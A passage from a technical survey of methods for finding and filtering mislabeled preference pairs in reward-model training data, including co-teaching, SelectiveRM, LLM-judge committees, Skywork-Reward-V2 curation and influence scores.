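of each batch. The network starts with nearly all the data, since wrong labels do little harm early on. From the tenth pass it trains only on the fraction 1 − τ with the lowest loss, to keep it from memorizing the rest.

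A network that chooses its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. Co-teaching therefore trains two networks with different starting weights. Each network selects the low-loss examples in a batch for the other to train on. If one network keeps a mislabeled example, that example goes to the other network, which may not have made the same mistake.

Han and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, after corrupting the training labels in two ways. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. The self-filtering method is MentorNet, which uses one network.

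| Wrong labels | Standard training | One network filters for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over the other nine classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over the other nine classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, all moved to one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

The second network made the most difference in the last row, where the correct label outnumbers the one wrong label by only 55 to 45. That row is the closest to preference data, because a preference label has only two possible values and so can be wrong in only one way. However, few preference datasets are likely to have so many wrong labels.

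The method is sensitive to the share of each batch it drops. On handwritten digits with 45% of the labels wrong, Han and colleagues got 87.6% accuracy when they dropped 45% of each batch, 97.9% when they dropped about 56%, and 69.5% when they dropped about 68%.

### Collaborative Reward Modeling

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) adapted co-teaching to reward models and called the method Collaborative Reward Modeling. They first computed the mean and variance of each HH-RLHF pair's loss over several training passes. They labeled the half of the pairs with the lowest mean loss robust and the other half non-robust. They also labeled the half with the highest variance ambiguous, so this group overlaps with the other two.

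The examples of non-robust pairs look mislabeled. In one, a new cat owner asks what the animal needs. The chosen response is "What do you want to know?", and the rejected one covers warmth, food and safety. The ambiguous examples look more like near ties. One has two long answers about making pizza at home, each with its own faults. But a cutoff at one half is arbitrary, and nobody thinks half of HH-RLHF is mislabeled, so the non-robust group must contain many correctly labeled pairs that are merely harder than average.

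The three groups motivate the method but play no part in it. The training procedure is as follows:

1. At the start of each pass, compute the margin of every pair with one of the two reward models, and sort the data from the largest margin to the smallest, so that easy pairs come first.
2. For each batch, let each model compute the losses and select the share 1 − η of pairs with the lowest.
3. Train each model on the pairs the other one selected.
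4. After the last pass, keep whichever model does better on held-out pairs and discard the other.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues set η, the share of data dropped, to 0.2 for the original data and for data with 20% of the labels flipped, and to 0.3 for data with 40% flipped. For real use, they suggest relabeling a random 5% of the dataset to estimate the error rate, but they did not test this step. In HH-RLHF, 5% is about 8,000 pairs. A sample of 500 would be enough to estimate the rate to within about four percentage points, if the new labels can be trusted.

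The main experiments trained two 3-billion-parameter Llama models on HH-RLHF for two passes. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for the full method and for versions with parts removed.

| Training method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| One model filters its own data | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| One model, sorted data, no filtering | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
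| Two models filter for each other, unsorted data | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Full method | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the full method beat standard training by almost 10 points. Sorting the data without dropping any pairs gained about 7 points over standard training at every flip rate, including zero. Adding the mutual filtering gained another 3.9 points on the original data, 3.6 at 20% flips and 2.9 at 40%. If the filter worked mainly by removing flipped labels, its contribution should grow as more labels are flipped, but it shrank slightly. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. At 20% flips, dropping 10%, 20% or 30% of each batch gave 77.1, 76.2 and 77.2, with no clear trend.

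The 10-point gain also depends on which test pairs count. RewardBench has four categories, and with 40% of the labels flipped the results were:

| Category | Standard training | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.4 | 85.2 |
| Chat Hard | 44.1 | 34.9 |
| Safety | 71.2 | 68.9 |
| Reasoning | 72.5 | 86.2 |

Two categories improved and two got worse. The unweighted average of the four rose only from 67.3 to 68.8, so nearly all of the advantage comes from Reasoning and its heavy weight in the overall score. Reasoning is also a doubtful measure of label quality here, because under standard training its score rose from 63.6 to 72.5 as the share of flipped labels increased from zero to 40%.

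Gains were smaller on other tests. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the full method improved accuracy from 68.1% to 72.4% with the original labels, but only from 60.0% to 61.1% with 40% of labels flipped. On RM-Bench, another public benchmark, the gain at 40% flips was 1.3 points. A model trained on Skywork-Reward, a more carefully curated dataset, gained almost 9 points on RewardBench at the same flip rate. The UltraFeedback comparison at 40% flips is unusable because the published scores for standard training are identical to the HH-RLHF scores with no flips.

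### How many flipped labels the loss finds

Zhang and colleagues flipped the labels themselves, so they could check how well loss identified the flipped pairs. With 40% of the labels flipped, they selected the 40% of pairs with the highest loss at the end of training. With the full method, 83% of the selected pairs had flipped labels, compared with 78% for a standard reward model and an expected 40% for random selection. Recall equals precision here because the number of selected pairs equals the number of flipped pairs.

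So plain loss from one ordinary model achieves most of the reduction in label errors. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, removing the 40% with the highest loss would cut the error rate from 40% to about 11% with the full method (6,800 flipped pairs among the remaining 60,000) and about 15% with the standard model (8,800 flipped pairs). These figures are for random flips on what appears to be Skywork-Reward, where most of the original labels are sound. Precision is probably lower on ordinary crowd labels, where errors are concentrated on difficult pairs.

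The training procedure itself filters less well than you would expect from these numbers, because sorting interferes with filtering. If the batches follow the sorted order, the last ones in a pass consist mostly of low-margin pairs. If 83% of the pairs in those batches are flipped, dropping 30% of each batch still leaves at least 53 flipped pairs out of every 70 that remain. The early batches also lose 30% of their pairs, even though they are nearly clean. This hardly matters in the first pass, since the margins of an untrained reward model are close to arbitrary. In the second pass, a single cutoff for the whole dataset would remove more flipped labels while dropping the same number of pairs.

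### Confirmation bias in self-filtering

The version in which one model filtered its own data scored 67.56 with 40% of labels flipped, 6.8 points below the full method. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to confirmation bias, in which a model that selects pairs by its own loss keeps the ones that agree with its current mistakes.

Filtering out high-loss pairs can amplify a small bias. Suppose that in some group of pairs the longer response is better 60% of the time, and every label is correct. A reward model that has so far learned only to prefer longer responses has a high loss on the other 40%. Dropping the 30% of pairs with the highest loss removes three quarters of the pairs in which the shorter response is better. The remaining pairs favor length by 60 to 10, and the reward margin that fits them best rises from 0.41 to 1.79. On the next pass, the dropped pairs have even higher losses,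 so the filter drops them again.

The size of the effect is hard to tell from the table because the description of the self-filtering model leaves out whether it trained on sorted data. If it did, filtering lowered its score by about 4 points compared with sorting alone when 40% of labels were flipped. If it did not, filtering raised its score by about 3 points over standard training, and the fair comparison is with two models on unsorted data, which scored 4.7 points higher than the self-filtering model. In both cases, letting another model choose the data worked better than self-filtering.

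Two reward models did better when they selected training data for each other than when they were trained separately. Zhang and colleagues trained two models separately on the original HH-RLHF data and combined them at test time, which gave 68.8 on RewardBench. The two models that had selected data for each other scored 76.4 and 77.6 individually. Training two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models this way took 2.6 times as much compute as training one, while training a single 7-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as much. The larger model scored 73.0, about 4 points less than the pair.

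Exchanging selections protects only against mistakes that the two models do not share. Two copies of one base model, trained on the same labels, will share many. If both have learned to prefer longer responses, they will discard the same correct pairs, those in which the shorter response is better. Pairing a Llama model with a Qwen model of the same size gave 78.8 on the original data, against 77.6 for two Llamas and 77.2 for two Qwens. This is consistent with different base models sharing fewer mistakes, but differences this small could be chance.

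### SelectiveRM

A pair's loss depends only on its own label and score. SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also uses the model's predictions for similar examples. It works on single responses, each labeled good or bad, rather than on preference pairs.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. In SelectiveRM, one set holds the recorded labels and the other holds the model's predictions. The cost of matching the label of response i to the prediction for response j is

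C(i, j) = ‖z(i) − z(j)‖² + ℓ(label of i, prediction for j).

Here a language model with frozen weights computes z, an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. The first term is the semantic distance between the two responses. The second is the usual loss, which is large when the label and the prediction disagree.

Suppose a response is labeled "bad" and the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being good. Its own loss is 2.30, so small-loss selection would probably drop it. Suppose also that a similar response lies at a squared distance of 0.3, and the model gives it a 0.4 probability of being good. The label "bad" has a loss of 0.51 on this neighbor, so matching the two gives a total of 0.3 + 0.51 = 0.81, which is low enough to keep the first response. If the model is confident that all the nearby responses are good, the label "bad" fits only responses far away, and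 every possible match has a high total.

SelectiveRM uses partial optimal transport, which matches only a fraction κ of the total, whereas standard optimal transport has to match every label. The optimal solution therefore leaves out the labels with the worst matches. Each retained label then trains the model's prediction for the response it was matched to. The solution changes as the model learns, so a label left out early can return later.

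SelectiveRM keeps a fraction κ = 1 − ρ of the labels, where ρ is the estimated share of wrong labels. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a software library that implements confident learning. In tests with known flip rates, performance was best when κ was close to the true share of correct labels.

The experiments used numerical ratings from the HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets; the last rates how harmful a response is. The researchers split the ratings into two classes, flipped 20% of the training labels and measured the mean squared error on unmodified test labels. Of the fifteen other noise-handling methods, ILDE, which adjusts labels based on each example's content, was the strongest overall.

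| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM's error was 21%, 8% and 30% lower than co-teaching's on the three datasets, but only 5%, 1% and 8% lower than ILDE's. Co-teaching did little better than standard training.

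The semantic distance mattered less than partial transport. With partial transport but no distance term, the error was 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062, so leaving out labels with a high transport cost accounts for about 85 to 90% of the improvement over standard training. This is puzzling because, without the distance term, the published cost function doesn't tie a label to its own response, so a label could be matched to any prediction in the batch that agrees with it.

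The setting also differs from ordinary reward model training. The trained part was a three-layer network on top of frozen embeddings, which in the main experiments came from an existing reward model. Those embeddings already reflected preferences learned from other data, which may have made wrong labels easier to spot than they would be when training a reward model from a base language model. Applying the method to preference pairs would also require a measure of distance between pairs, perhaps based on the difference between the embeddings of each pair's two responses.

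The injected flips also limit the evidence. The paper argues that real errors depend on the content of a response, but the flip rates it reports depend at most on whether the label is good or bad. Such random errors are scattered among correctly labeled neighbors, where a method that compares neighbors should find them most easily.

### Where loss misleads

Some correct labels have a high loss because the pair is hard. A pair of programs that differ by one bug produces weak updates, as Xie and colleagues showed, so its loss may still be near 0.69 when most other correct pairs are at 0.3 or below. Small-loss selection would discard many such pairs, although they teach the reward model to check the code rather than its appearance. Liu and colleagues criticize small-loss selection more generally because the examples it selects tend to be easy and have small gradients, which slows learning, and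 may not be varied enough for the model to generalize.

The removal of exceptions to simple patterns may explain Collaborative Reward Modeling's low score on Chat Hard, a category of deliberately tricky comparisons. With 40% of labels flipped, the method scored 34.9%, well below chance and 9 points below standard training. The evidence is weak, though, because the method did slightly better than standard training on Chat Hard at 20% flips and about the same on the original data.

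Correctly labeled pairs on rare topics can also have high loss. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) calls an example easy when its gradient points the same way as those of many others, so difficulty depends on the rest of the dataset. A model trained on hard photographs classified only 17% of easy ones correctly, compared with 71% for a model trained on other easy photographs. In a preference dataset of 100,000 pairs, 50 might concern inheritance law. If few other pairs have similar gradients, the reward model learns these 50 late. A filter that drops the 20,000 pairs with the highest loss could then remove all 50, even if their labels are correct. Ranking pairs within each topic would keep some of them, but it would also keep more errors in topics where the labels are bad.

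Systematic errors, by contrast, have low loss because the reward model learns them. In the earlier example, annotators favor the more confident of two mathematical proofs and so mislabel 70% of such pairs. A reward model that learns this pattern gives the wrong labels a probability of about 0.7, for a loss of 0.36, and the correct ones about 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. Dropping the 30% of these pairs with the highest loss therefore removes every correct label.

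A longer training history or a second model trained on the same labels would not help, because both models learn the wrong labels first. Comparing a proof with similar proofs does not help if they have the same kind of wrong label. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* acknowledges this limit in SelectiveRM, which assumes that correct labels are more consistent with similar responses than wrong labels are. Errors that resemble a genuine pattern can break that assumption.

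## Second opinions from language-model judges and independent reward models

Margins and losses come from models trained on the suspect labels, so they tend to miss errors that follow a pattern. A model that was not trained on those labels can catch these errors. In the mathematical proof example, where 70 of every 100 labels are wrong, a judge that ranks proofs correctly 90% of the time would flag 63 of the wrong labels and only 3 of the 30 correct ones. If the judge shares the annotators' preference for confident proofs, it will miss most of the wrong labels.

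The outside model can be an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses) or a reward model that someone else trained on other data.

### Scoring, comparing and the order of the responses

Yeh and Li have GPT-4o score both responses and treat the label as wrong if the rejected response gets the higher score. This rule keeps the label when the scores are equal, which is common. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025) that GPT-4 often gave both responses in an UltraFeedback pair the same score.

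The alternative is to show the judge both responses and ask which is better. Many judges favor a response because of its position in the prompt, so developers usually randomize the order. This keeps the bias from favoring chosen or rejected responses across the whole dataset, but position still biases individual verdicts. Asking twice, with the order swapped, removes more of the bias.

Flagging a pair only when a judge favors the rejected response in both presentation orders can remove many flags on near ties while keeping most flags on mislabeled pairs. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first in 70% of near ties. If it sees each pair once, in random order, it flags half of them. If a flag requires both orders to favor the rejected response, and the two verdicts are independent, the share flagged falls to 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Now suppose that on mislabeled pairs the judge picks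 the better response 95% of the time when it comes first and 85% when it comes second. Requiring both verdicts lowers the share flagged only from 90% to 81%.

In a dataset with 10,000 mislabeled pairs and 30,000 near ties, a judge that compares each pair once, in random order, would flag 9,000 mislabeled pairs and 15,000 near ties. Precision would be 37.5% if the judge flagged no other pairs, and lower if it did. Comparing each pair in both orders would flag about 8,100 mislabeled pairs and 6,300 near ties, which would raise precision to 56% under the same assumption. Most of the false alarms occur because the judge has to pick a winner, so its choices on near ties are random. Letting it answer "tie" would remove more of them.

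Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a preference for longer ones, because the longer answer is the same in both orders. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) instead uses directions in a model's internal representation to locate its position and length biases and switch them off.

A direct comparison of two candidates can also serve as a check on a preference label derived from their scores. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), three judges score each candidate from 1 to 5, and the median scores determine the preference pairs. A separate judge pass then compares the two candidates directly, and only pairs on which both methods agree stay in the dataset.

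### Committees and correlated votes

Yeh and Li also test a committee of six public reward models. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Majority voting flags a label when at least four models vote against it, while unanimous voting requires all six.

Suppose each of six judges spots a wrong label 75% of the time and wrongly objects to a correct one 25% of the time. The table shows the results of applying both rules to 10,000 pairs, 1,000 of them mislabeled. For partly shared errors, suppose also that all six judges give one common verdict on 40% of pairs and err independently on the rest, so any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4.

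| Judges' errors | Rule | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 750 | 2,250 | 25% |
| Independent | Majority | 831 | 338 | 71% |
| Independent | Unanimous | 178 | 2 | 99% |
| Partly shared | Majority | 798 | 1,103 | 42% |
| Partly shared | Unanimous | 407 | 901 | 31% |
| Fully shared | Either | 750 | 2,250 | 25% |

When judges' errors are independent, majority voting beats a single judge on both precision and recall, while requiring unanimity gives near-perfect precision but loses most of the recall. When errors are fully shared, six judges give the same verdicts as one and take six times the compute. Partly shared errors hurt unanimity most. Its precision falls from 99% to 31%, because nearly all of its false alarms come from mistakes that all six judges make together.

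Language-model judges make partly correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority vote of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model matched or beat the panel.

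Some of those shared errors may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the 100 people disagreed. If nine models reject an answer that only a narrow majority chose, they are not clearly wrong. Still, differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, and preference pairs from RewardBench gave a similar result of 2.0 effective votes.

More accurate judges still make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two judges that each misjudge 8% of pairs would both wrongly flag about 580 of 90,000 correctly labeled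 pairs if their errors were independent, but about 4,400 if they failed together 7.7 times as often.

The obvious remedy is to mix different kinds of judges, but the evidence for it is uneven. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on synthetic e-commerce labels, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found a similar family effect on UltraFeedback but not on RewardBench. Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more, with an error correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with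 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies, so the extra independence did not make up for the small models' lower accuracy.

A committee can also give less weight to redundant votes. To score a verdict, Hossain and colleagues divide the number of judges supporting it by the square root of the sum of all the entries in those judges' error-correlation matrix. Six votes score 2.4 if the judges' errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Estimating the correlations requires trusted labels, and the method helps only when most judges share the same errors. Hossain and colleagues also used a procedure to select among voting rules, and it chose plain majority voting on all eight outside datasets.

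### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the largest published example of cleaning preference data with outside models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs contain text that language models wrote.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, verified a "gold" set using search engines, code execution and language models. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over nine months, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. LLM judges labeled a larger "silver" set. In each round, Liu and colleagues did the following:

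1. They trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool: eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, and fewer the more confidently it got the pair right.
3. They had several LLM judges label the retrieved pairs in random order, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. They combined repeated answers from each judge, then combined the judges.

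The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labels. If the best reward model from the first stage gave the recorded label a probability above 0.5 (a positive margin), the pair passed without review. The rest went to the LLM judges, again with human-labeled examples in the prompt. This saves a great deal of computation, but it treats a label with a probability of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99, and it passes any wrong label to which the reward model gives a probability above 0.5.

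To address that weakness, Liu and colleagues added a second check that uses a separate gold reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair passes if its recorded label agrees with the gold model and with either the LLM judges or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labeling.

Liu and colleagues tested these filters by having people review samples of the pairs each filter would keep or flip. The table gives the share of decisions the reviewers agreed with.

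| Filter | Kept labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier public reward models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The off-the-shelf committee in the first row scored 60%, so flipping every label it flagged would introduce two errors for every three it corrected. Combining the two public models gained nothing, since they scored 57% and 61% alone. They came from the same developer, which makes shared errors likely. The result in the last row is much better, although a 14% disagreement rate among kept pairs would still leave millions of doubtful labels if it held across the whole dataset.

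Liu and colleagues compared curated pairs with raw data using an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs. Training on 12 million additional raw pairs did not beat the initial model. Curated pairs kept improving the reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 of them beat the best earlier public model, which had 70 billion parameters. The next table shows average benchmark scores during the first stage.

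| Training data | Start | After round 4 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pairs | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by reward model and LLM judges alone | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

By round 8, automatic filtering accounted for 2.0 points of the 6.8-point gain over raw data, and human guidance for the other 4.8. In a separate single-round test, LLM judges without human examples improved the reward model by only 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been too weak. They also note that language models had labeled much of the raw data, which matters because a second opinion from a similar model adds little.

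Part of the gain may come from the training pairs resembling the benchmark pairs. Liu and colleagues observe that benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner, and their annotators prioritized clear, objective pairs and discarded those they could not decide. A reward model trained on such pairs should do well on these benchmarks, whether or not it handles close calls better.

### How often an independent reward model disagrees

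Djuhera and colleagues used an independent reward model, FsfairX, to audit five open datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs (about 75% for UltraFeedback). Agreement was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected program is a copy of the chosen one with bugs deliberately added.

The other 20 to 30% can include the reward model's errors as well as label errors. If the reward model ranks a fraction a of pairs correctly, and its errors are independent of those in a fraction e of the labels, the formula for random flips gives an expected agreement of (1 − e)a + e(1 − a). An agreement of 75% fits perfect labels and a reward model that is right 75% of the time. It fits equally well with a model that is right 85% of the time and labels that are wrong 14% of the time, in which case about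 half of the flagged pairs are mislabeled. FsfairX is not accurate enough to show which explanation is correct. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark results, it matched 63% of human preferences collected from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous responses. In HelpSteer, the score differences also cluster around zero, so many of the disagreements there are probably near ties.

Filtering still helped. Djuhera and colleagues removed every pair that FsfairX ranked in the opposite order from its label, then used DPO to train two policies on the rest. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

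| Dataset | Llama 8B, all pairs | Llama 8B, filtered | Qwen 7B, all pairs | Qwen 7B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

The gains are small, about 0.5 to 1.5 points, but positive in all ten cases. There is no comparison with removing the same number of pairs at random, though chance alone would be unlikely to produce ten gains out of ten. The gains also do not show that the removed labels were wrong, because removing near ties could help too.

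Whether FsfairX agreed with a pair's label mattered more than the size of the score gap. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, removing the pairs where FsfairX disagreed with the label raised the average score by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the largest score gaps lowered the average by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen.

Djuhera and colleagues also pooled the five datasets and selected pairs by reward alone. This mixture scored 51.7 with Llama and 57.8 with Qwen, about two points below unfiltered TuluDPO. Selecting for prompt quality and task balance as well raised the scores to 56.0 and 62.1, with 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO. Removing the reward filter from this combined recipe lowered them to 52.9 and 58.8. A reward filter changes the mix of topics as well as the error rate, and the effect of the changed mix can outweigh that of the changed error rate.

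### Whose standard the labels follow

The main objection to outside judges is that they replace the annotators' standard with their own. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs of responses to patients with serious diagnoses, each with one candid response and one gentle one. Annotators chose the candid response in 60 pairs and the gentle one in 40, and none of these labels is a mistake. A judge that always favors gentleness would flag the 60 candid labels. Deleting those pairs leaves only the 40 that favor gentleness, so a reward model trained on the cleaned dataset would learn the minority's preference as if all the annotators shared it.

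More capable judges can still make correlated errors. The three frontier models that averaged 92% on RewardBench matched only 71% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, and their errors there had a correlation of 0.60. Either those labels are poor or the models share a standard that differs from the annotators', and the judges' votes alone are not enough to tell which.

Liu and colleagues use human-verified examples to guide the judges in their pipeline. They tested this approach by having judges relabel the gold pairs and measuring agreement with the gold labels, separately for objective and subjective preferences.

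| Method | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| LLM judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |

The anchoring moves judges toward the gold labels, and they end up closer to those labels than people without tools. But the comparison favors the LLM-assisted methods because the gold annotators also used language models, which drafted guidelines for each pair that the annotators then edited and followed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this protocol may miss minority preferences.

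The anchor stops the judges from applying their own standard, but they instead apply the standard of a team of fewer than 20 people. This matters little when a language model wrote the original labels. When the labels came from people whose preferences the developer wants to learn, the examples should come from those same people and include pairs on which they disagreed.

### When the judge has seen the dataset

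An outside model is independent only if it did not train on the dataset it checks. FsfairX trained on UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO includes pairs from UltraFeedback, so FsfairX's scores on TuluDPO are partly in-sample. They probably miss some of the mislabeled pairs, as in-sample margins do. HelpSteer3 is a cleaner test because it came out after FsfairX, and filtering it produced gains at the low end of the range.

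Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with a second reward model on TuluDPO and ORPO and found similarly shaped distributions of score differences. This is weak evidence that the models agree, since two models can have the same distribution and flag different pairs.

Yeh and Li restricted their committee to models without known contamination. Leaderboards usually use that term for training on a benchmark's test data, so the models may still have trained on the dataset being cleaned. Liu and colleagues removed duplicates across their whole collection and kept the pairs for the two stages separate, which helps the audit because the reward model that filtered the second-stage pairs had not trained on them. They also searched for overlapping text, but that protects their benchmark scores rather than the audit.

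LLM judges are harder to check because developers rarely publish the judges' training data. One test is to collect a few hundred new pairs from the same annotators and compare the judge's agreement on them with its agreement on the published dataset. If the two sets are similarly difficult, much higher agreement on the published pairs would suggest that the judge was trained on their labels.

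## Using a small set of trusted labels

A small set of carefully checked pairs lets a developer decide which standard the labels should meet, which agreement within the noisy data can't do. In the mathematical proof example, 70% of the labels favor the worse proof, and the labels look the same as they would if the more confident proof were better 70% of the time. If mathematicians check 100 of the pairs, they will find about 70 wrong labels, give or take nine, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. None of the 13 cleaning methods that Yeh and Li compare uses a checked set.

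Checking 100 pairs estimates the error rate but doesn't show which of the unchecked labels are wrong. One way to find them is to estimate how each training pair affects a reward model's loss on the trusted pairs. Another is to train a language model on the trusted pairs and use it to check the others.

### The influence score

An influence function estimates how a model's validation loss would change if one training example had more or less weight. The direct approach would be to retrain without the example, once for every example in the dataset. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive the standard shortcut:

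1. Training ends at weights where the gradient of the average training loss is zero.
2. Give one pair a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves by some amount Δ. To a first approximation, HΔ + εg = 0, where g is the gradient of that pair's loss. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. So Δ = −εH⁻¹g.
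3. If v is the gradient of the validation loss, the move changes that loss by vᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives

influence = −vᵀH⁻¹g.

A positive score means that extra weight on the pair raises the validation loss, so the pair is harmful as judged by the trusted labels, while a negative score means the pair helps. Some papers reverse the sign. Removing one of n pairs is equivalent to setting ε = −1/n, so it should change the validation loss by about −influence/n.

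For a preference pair, g is −σ(−m) times the gradient of the margin m. The score is large and positive when the model fits the pair badly and raising the pair's margin would lower the margins of the trusted pairs. Swapping the two responses reverses the score's sign. If the model has memorized a wrong label, the score shrinks along with the gradient but stays positive, which still marks the pair as harmful.

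The Hessian matters when a pair is good in one respect and bad in another. Suppose a reward model has two weights, one for accuracy and one for length. In the trusted pair, the chosen response is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter than the rejected one. All margins are zero, and the loss curves four times as sharply along the length weight as along the accuracy weight because the training pairs differ mostly in length.

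| Chosen response in the training pair | Score without the Hessian | Score with the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| One unit longer and less accurate | +0.50 | +0.31 |
| One unit longer and more accurate | 0 | −0.19 |

Without the Hessian, the score only compares the directions of the two gradients, which is called gradient similarity. The second pair then scores as neutral, because its benefit for accuracy cancels its harm for length. Including the Hessian makes the harm count for less, because many other pairs already determine the weight on length and one more would barely change it.

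The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks. Zhu and Cangelosi replaced H with an approximation that is always invertible. They predicted the effects of training on random halves of four image datasets, and their predictions had average rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.50 with the actual effects. Influence scores are thus rough estimates even in settings simpler than reward modeling.

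They also describe self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss, which needs no trusted set. Of the 20 handwritten digits with the strongest self-influence in a standard dataset, 16 were mislabeled or ambiguous. But self-influence only measures how poorly an example fits the rest of the data, so it misses systematic errors, as the training loss does.

### Making the score affordable

A reward model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines several approximations to make influence functions feasible to compute for a model of this size.

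They froze the base model and trained only a low-rank adapter, a set of small added matrices with 42 million weights in total. Each pair's gradient still takes up 160 MB, so 100,000 pairs take up 15.6 TB.

An existing method called DataInf avoids building or inverting the Hessian. It replaces the inverse of an average over pairs with an average of inverses, each of which has a simple formula:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) Σ [I − ggᵀ / (λ + gᵀg)],

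where I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive constant and the sum runs over the n training pairs. Computing influence then takes only dot products between gradients.

Min and colleagues also compressed the gradients. They shuffled each gradient's 42 million entries, multiplied each entry by a random sign, divided the entries into about 65,000 equal bins and added up each bin. The random signs make products of unrelated entries cancel on average, so dot products between gradients stay about the same. Each gradient shrinks to 256 KB, and 100,000 of them fit into 24 GB. Computing and compressing that many took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and detected flipped labels about equally well.

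### Detecting length bias and sycophancy

Min and colleagues tested the scores on two sets of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs in which they had planted errors. To create length bias, they took a random 20% of the pairs and made the longer response the chosen one, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. To create sycophancy bias, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how much each response flattered or gave in to the user, then flipped labels where the chosen response was slightly less sycophantic than the rejected one, which changed 4.17% of all labels.

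Each bias had its own validation set. The Concise set had 2,629 pairs in which the annotators chose the shorter response, and the Less Sycophantic set had 171 in which they chose the less sycophantic one. These were ordinary HH-RLHF labels that happened to go against the bias, and nobody rechecked them, so they are trusted only in a weak sense.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B reward models for four passes and ranked the training pairs by influence. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly picked flipped pair ranks as more suspect than a randomly picked unflipped one. A random ranking scores 0.5.

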